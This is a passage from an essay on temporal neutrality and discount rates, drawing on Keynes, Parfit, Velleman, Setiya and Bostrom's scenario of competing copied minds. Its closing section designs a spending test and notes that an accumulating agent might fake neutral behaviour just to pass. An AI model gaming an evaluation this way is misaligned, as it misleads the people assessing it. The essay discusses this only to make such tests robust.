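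Peter Diamond published a proof of this kind of conflict in 1965. Koopmans had shown in 1960 that anyone who ranks endless futures under a set of reasonable-looking conditions must discount later well-being. Mintz-Woo reports that Broome responds by rejecting continuity. That seems right in this example, because a benefit that people postpone for ever never arrives, and a rule that treats this as no loss is a strange reason to favour earlier generations.

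Without continuity, however, a neutral person may be unable to compare some futures. Consider these two:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being in future A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | … |
| Well-being in future B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | … |
| Which has the higher total so far | A | B | A | B | A | B | … |

The lead changes with every generation, so the running totals never settle which future is better. Any positive discount rate, however small, favours A.

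These results are a problem for people who want a complete theory of endless futures. They give the Lowes little support, because a discount rate of 0.0001% would resolve the comparison as well as 2% would. A small yearly risk of extinction would also resolve it, without any pure time preference.

### What experts recommend

Experts on discounting do not agree on temporal neutrality, but many of them come close to it. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of more than 200 experts on how governments should discount the costs and benefits of long-term projects. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% a year and the mean was 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). At least half of the experts chose a rate below the Hardings' 1%, and a smaller number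 with much higher rates raised the average.

Those differences matter a great deal over centuries. A benefit 500 years away keeps about 8% of its weight at a rate of 0.5%, but only 0.4% at a rate of 1.1%.

The experts were closer to agreement on the overall rate, which also reflects things like economic growth. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% in an early version of the study, but more than three quarters found 2% acceptable. This tells us little about their view of patience. In the Ramsey equation, with growth of 1% a year, a person with no pure time preference and a curvature of 2 arrives at 2%, and so does a person with a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 1. (Most of the experts did not follow the simple equation in any case.)

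They recommended giving more weight to ethical considerations than to factual ones such as market interest rates, though most wanted to use both. Frikk Nesje, Drupp and their colleagues compared philosophers with economists in 2023 and found that the two groups agreed on climate policy but for different reasons.

Disagreement among experts may be a reason to act more patiently. Cowen describes an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that if we are unsure which discount rate is right, we should average the weights that the rates give to a benefit, not the rates themselves. Suppose someone thinks that 0% and 2% are equally likely to be right. For a benefit a century away, the weights are 100% and 14%. Their average is 57%, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 0.6%. For a benefit five centuries away, the average is just over 50%, and the equivalent rate is only 0.14%. The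 higher rate hardly affects this average because it gives the benefit almost no weight.

A Lowe could be 95% sure that a 2% discount rate was right and still be in this position. If he gave the remaining 5% to neutrality, he would weight a benefit in 500 years at about 5% of its full value, roughly a thousand times as much as his own rate allows. He might object that a view he thinks is almost certainly wrong should not control his decisions about the far future. He might also say that his discount rate is just a preference, so there is no correct rate for him to be unsure about. In that case he has no reason to average the rates, but neither he nor the Hardings can call the other's rate a mistake.

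## Testing the claim that the value of present enjoyment is lost

A Lowe could admit that his discount rate was a mistake and still think that a world without people like him would lack something. John Maynard Keynes gave the classic account of what it might lack in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930).

### Jam tomorrow

Keynes expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times richer within a century. Once people no longer had to struggle for a living, he thought, they could look honestly at what he called purposiveness, which means caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality or immediate effects. Keynes's purposive man loves his cat's kittens' kittens rather than his cat, and makes jam only for tomorrow. Keynes thought such a man was chasing a false immortality by always pushing his interest in what he does further into the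 future.

He illustrated this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor comes to collect a debt that doubles every year and now stands at £2,000. The Professor, who owes it, offers him £4,000 if he waits another year. The tailor agrees and leaves, and the Professor explains to the children that the tailor will go on waiting until he dies. Saving is worthwhile only for what it eventually pays for, so a person who always postpones spending never gets what made saving worthwhile.

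Keynes hoped that abundance would restore an older morality, in which avarice is a vice and people honour those who can enjoy things directly. People would come to consider the love of money as a possession, rather than as a means to enjoyment, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity." But he wanted avarice to continue for at least another hundred years, because it would bring the abundance. He added that it would still be reasonable to strive for other people's benefit when it was no longer reasonable to strive for one's own.

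Keynes conceded that some people would go on blindly pursuing wealth, and thought that everyone else could stop applauding them. He did not consider how much they would come to own. If Trammell is right that the people who are hardest to satisfy will end up with most of the capital, abundance would leave most of the world's wealth with the most purposive people instead of ending purposiveness.

Purposiveness differs from temporal neutrality. Suppose the tailor could trust the Professor to pay, gave equal weight to every year of his family's future, and had a curvature of 2. By the growth rule, he would collect about £590 this year and leave the rest to double. Next year the debt would be about £2,830, and he would collect about £830 of it. In Keynes's own example of successful saving, Britain's foreign investments earned about 6½% a year, and for some 250 years the country had spent roughly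 half of such earnings and reinvested the rest. A temporally neutral saver with a curvature of 2 would do the same, so she would have some of her returns to enjoy every year.

The complaint about lost enjoyment could refer to the extra weight that people give to the near future, their ability to be absorbed in what they are doing, or consumption and enjoyment themselves. Selection for patience removes the extra weight by definition, but it may or may not affect the other two.

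### Extra weight on the near

Most people would notice if they came to care equally about all parts of their lives, because most of us have strong preferences that conflict with equal concern, as Scheffler (2021) points out in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*. But a neutral person still cares about today's pleasures as much as any other day's. Anyone who regrets losing the extra weight on the present has to explain what was good about it.

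Bernard Williams suggested an answer in his 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*. He rejected the idea that people should care equally about every part of their lives, and held that the correct perspective on one's life is "from now." *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a teaching handout on the essay, explains that Williams objected to treating a life as a rectangle to be filled in as well as possible. In his view, a person's reasons for going on come from her present projects and attachments. Even if she expects to have better values later, she can criticise her present values only because she is already dissatisfied with them.

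Suppose a thirty-year-old composer knows that at sixty she will care only about her garden. A neutral planner would save for the garden as if she already loved it. Williams could reply that her music gives her the reason to want to reach sixty at all. That seems a good reason for some partiality towards what she cares about now, but it doesn't support a discount rate. If she is writing an opera that needs twenty years of work and saving, what she cares about now makes her patient. The objection also has little force for a copied mind whose projects never change.

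Impatient people have good things early, and some philosophers think the order of events affects how good a life is. In the 1980s Michael Slote compared two politicians. One spends most of his career out of power, wins office late and dies while still doing valuable work. The other wins the same office young, does as much good, and then permanently loses power. Slote thought people would naturally find the first man more fortunate, and concluded that what happens late in life counts for more.

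In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) shares Slote's view of the case but explains it differently. Suppose a politician knew nothing about his life except that it would include ten years of success. Velleman suspects the politician would care whether the success rewarded a long effort or came just before a collapse, but not whether it came in his thirties or his fifties. Winning the lottery after years of failure might make him as happy from day to day as winning an election, but it would make his earlier struggles pointless. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage can be wasted if they end in divorce, or can become the foundation of the couple's later happiness. Velleman concludes that adding up how well off someone is at each moment does not give the value of their life.

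If he is right, a neutral planner who only adds up well-being will miss something, and so will a Lowe who adds it up with a discount. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) examines the idea that lives are better when well-being rises over time. If anything, that idea favours patience, because a saver's spending rises over time only if her discount rate is below the return on her savings. Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, is more sceptical. He holds that no period of life inherently counts for less than any other, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience.

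Velleman thinks it can be prudent to choose a smaller good now over a larger one later if that makes for a better life. For example, someone might spend her savings on a last journey with a dying friend. But a perfectly patient person could make the same choice, since patience doesn't stop her from caring about friendship or the shape of her life. Velleman says he is not defending any view about time preference. He argues that what is good for a person at a particular moment has its own authority, but he means this to apply equally to every moment.

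### Absorption in the present

The purposive man's problem may be his attention rather than his discount rate. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) distinguishes telic activities, such as walking home, which aim at an endpoint, from atelic ones, such as going for a walk, which do not. Someone who lives mainly for telic activities is always trying to be done with the things she values, which Setiya compares to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye." For example, a scientist who cares only about solving problems removes each problem from her life by solving it.

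Setiya's main example is John Stuart Mill, who had been brought up to reform the world. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all his reforms came about at once, and realised that he would not. Living longer would not solve the problem, because an immortal with only telic aims would complete more of them. Setiya recommends caring more about atelic activities, which a person already has in full while she is doing them. She might build a model with her friends in order to spend time with them, rather than to finish the model.

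A patient planner can enjoy the present as well as anyone. Her discount rate determines how much weight she gives a walk next year compared with one today, but not what she thinks about while walking. A Harding could settle the family budget in January and forget about it until the following year. She could also feel more excited about tonight's concert than about one in June without thinking that tonight's matters more.

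But some patient people may still lose the ability to enjoy the present. Competition could favour those who judge everything by its results, because they waste less time. When the Hardings skip a dinner with friends, they can invest only the money they save. If they put off too many of these evenings, they won't be able to make up for them later.

Walks and conversations cost very little, so people who live for them may save a great deal without giving up anything they want. Low spending is therefore poor evidence of a joyless life. But these activities take time, which makes them vulnerable where agents compete by working longer hours.

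Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, doubts that absorption alone can make a life meaningful. His example is someone who gives up on projects to go for walks, smoke weed and hang out with friends. Such a life contains plenty of atelic activity but little to be proud of. An accountant who helps cheat pensioners also cannot redeem his work by concentrating on the mathematics. Kauppinen defends projects that build on one another, along with commitments such as raising children or governing a country. These commitments have no finishing point, but they realise something valuable only while people keep them up.

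MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes Setiya giving parenting as an example of an atelic activity, so the two philosophers' views are closer than they first appear. If either is right about parenting, patience can support some of the best things in the present. A father who cared only about this evening would be a worse father, and would probably enjoy the evening less.

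People tend to care more about pains still to come than about pains that are over, an attitude that is easy to confuse with impatience. A hospital patient who cannot remember whether she had a long, painful operation yesterday or is about to have a short one will usually hope that she had the long one. In an interview, Parfit (1995) called this the bias towards the future and distinguished it from the bias towards the near, which is impatience.

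In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man without the bias towards the future. He enjoys looking back on a holiday as much as looking forward to one, and he feels no relief when a pain is over. Parfit thought this man would be better off than we are, especially in old age, when he would have little to look forward to but much to look back on. *Old Age and the Preference for the Future* replies that calling the ordinary attitude a bias assumes that something is wrong with it.

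Selection for patience would not produce people like Parfit's imagined man. Nobody can invest for the past, so caring about past pleasures makes a person neither richer nor poorer. A Harding with a discount rate of zero could be as relieved as anyone to leave the dentist. Parfit's man would also have less reason than most people to put pleasures off. Someone who enjoys anticipating a holiday but not remembering it gets more from it by booking far in advance. Parfit's man would enjoy both equally, so in a life of fixed length, each month of waiting would give him one more month of anticipation and one fewer month of memories.

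### Enjoyment that never arrives

Enjoyment itself could also disappear, and this would be the most serious loss. Bostrom (2004) notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that people evolved to joke, dance, play and fall in love in conditions where these tendencies helped them to reproduce. He then considers a future in which they no longer help. Copied minds might double in number within days, until each earned barely enough to keep running. A mind that spent an hour dancing would then have one less hour to earn the cost of another copy. The most successful minds might do nothing but dreary work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

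Bostrom considers whether showing off might preserve some of these activities, since a good poem or a lavish party is evidence of talent or wealth. But copied minds would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could certify their abilities more efficiently. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own property. Bostrom offers the scenario as a reason to doubt that evolution can be trusted to produce good results, not as a prediction that fun will vanish.

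Bostrom calls agents that still care about such activities eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. Competition could drive them to extinction, or they could survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. The second outcome happens to a temporally neutral agent that competes with a pure accumulator. The neutral agent keeps getting richer and enjoys more each year, so it loses nothing it had. Bostrom still calls this outcome a disaster, because the resources that other agents claimed could have supported far more flourishing.

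In a bleaker scenario, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised modules until no conscious beings remain. Such a society might be rich and technologically advanced, but nobody would be there to benefit from it.

How much enjoyment is lost depends on how far selection goes. Suppose several families earn the same 4% return as the Hardings and Lowes and all have a curvature of 2. The last column compares their total shortfalls from the greatest possible satisfaction, again with every year weighted equally.

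| Discount rate | Share of wealth spent each year | Yearly growth of wealth | Total shortfall compared with the neutral plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the Lowes) | 3% | 1% | 33% larger |
| 1% (the Hardings) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 7% larger |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | Smallest possible |
| −2% | 1% | 3% | 33% larger |
| −3% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 129% larger |
| −4% | 0% | 4% | Infinite |

By this measure, selection for patience increases enjoyment up to the point of neutrality and reduces it beyond that. The loss of enjoyment is the same two points past neutrality as two points short of it. A Lowe would not accept the measure, since he doesn't give every year equal weight. But he would agree about the last row, where the family behaves like a pure accumulator and nobody ever enjoys the wealth.

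### Whether waiting pays

The top rows of the table show that impatience destroys enjoyment too. In *Rationality and Time*, also from 1984, Parfit imagined a man called Proximus, who cares more about his near future just because it is near. He puts off pains even when he knows that delay will make them worse. He might avoid having a tooth filled this week and need it pulled next year. He would suffer less without this attitude.

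Patient agents might also enjoy more later than they give up now. After two centuries, the pure accumulator that earned 5% was about 148 times as rich as the neutral agent. If the accumulator then began to spend, the value of having waited would depend on what the money bought. Making the same few people richer would achieve very little. To the neutral agent, even unlimited wealth in every year after the two hundredth would be worth no more than what it would lose by halving its spending for about the first three months.

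If the money supported more people instead, 148 times the wealth could mean 148 times as many good lives. Someone who thinks that creating happy people makes the world better could then find a long wait well worth it, provided the wait eventually ends.

Growth must stop eventually, because the matter and energy within reach are finite. After that, a eudaemonic agent that had been saving for later enjoyment would gain nothing by waiting longer. If agents were racing to claim unowned resources, it could save almost as much as a pure accumulator until the race ended and enjoy itself afterwards, so it might lose very little.

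Bostrom is less confident. Agents with no interest in flourishing might become powerful enough to rob the others or get the law changed in their favour. The savers' values might also change while they wait. With a 1% yearly chance of a permanent change, the original values would have only a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. And if many agents wanted flourishing to exist but did not care who paid for it, each might leave the others to pay.

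Keynes feared something similar for the people of his time. He thought they had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy," and that most of those who already had money and no duties were using their leisure badly.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. It could tax agents that don't care about flourishing and subsidise those that do. Trammell and Patel's minimum spending rule would serve a similar purpose. Bostrom argues that a single country could not keep up such a policy for long, because countries that cared only about output would overtake it. He admits that a singleton might become oppressive and permanent.

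### Telling a neutral agent from an accumulator

Someone who wanted to protect enjoyment would need to know which savers intended to stop saving, and the growth of their fortunes might not show this. If an agent spends half of what its wealth earns, someone is enjoying at least some of the money now. But very low spending is ambiguous, because a neutral agent with a curvature of 1 and only a slight fear of extinction would also spend almost nothing.

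The clearest case is one where waiting earns nothing. The growth rule then implies that a neutral agent spends the same amount every year, whatever its curvature. Suppose an agent with no other money receives $1 million that earns no return, can be spent only on the agent's own enjoyment and expires after fifty years. With a curvature of 2, the agent's yearly spending would be as follows.

| Agent | Spending at the start | Spending at the end | Left when the fund expires |
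|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2% | $25,400 | $15,400 | Nothing |
| Temporally neutral | $20,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Discount rate of −2% | $15,400 | $25,400 | Nothing |
| Pure accumulator | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

An agent with other money would spoil the test by living on the fund while the rest of its wealth grew. The tester could avoid this by using a new trust with the same rules, or a new copy of the same mind. An accumulator that expected to gain from looking neutral might spend the fund just to pass, so the agent should gain nothing by passing. The tester would also have to check that someone was enjoying what the money bought, since Bostrom's unconscious modules could also use up resources.

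People could wait for growth to end and see who began to spend, but by then the accumulators might own nearly everything, and it would be too late to do much about them.
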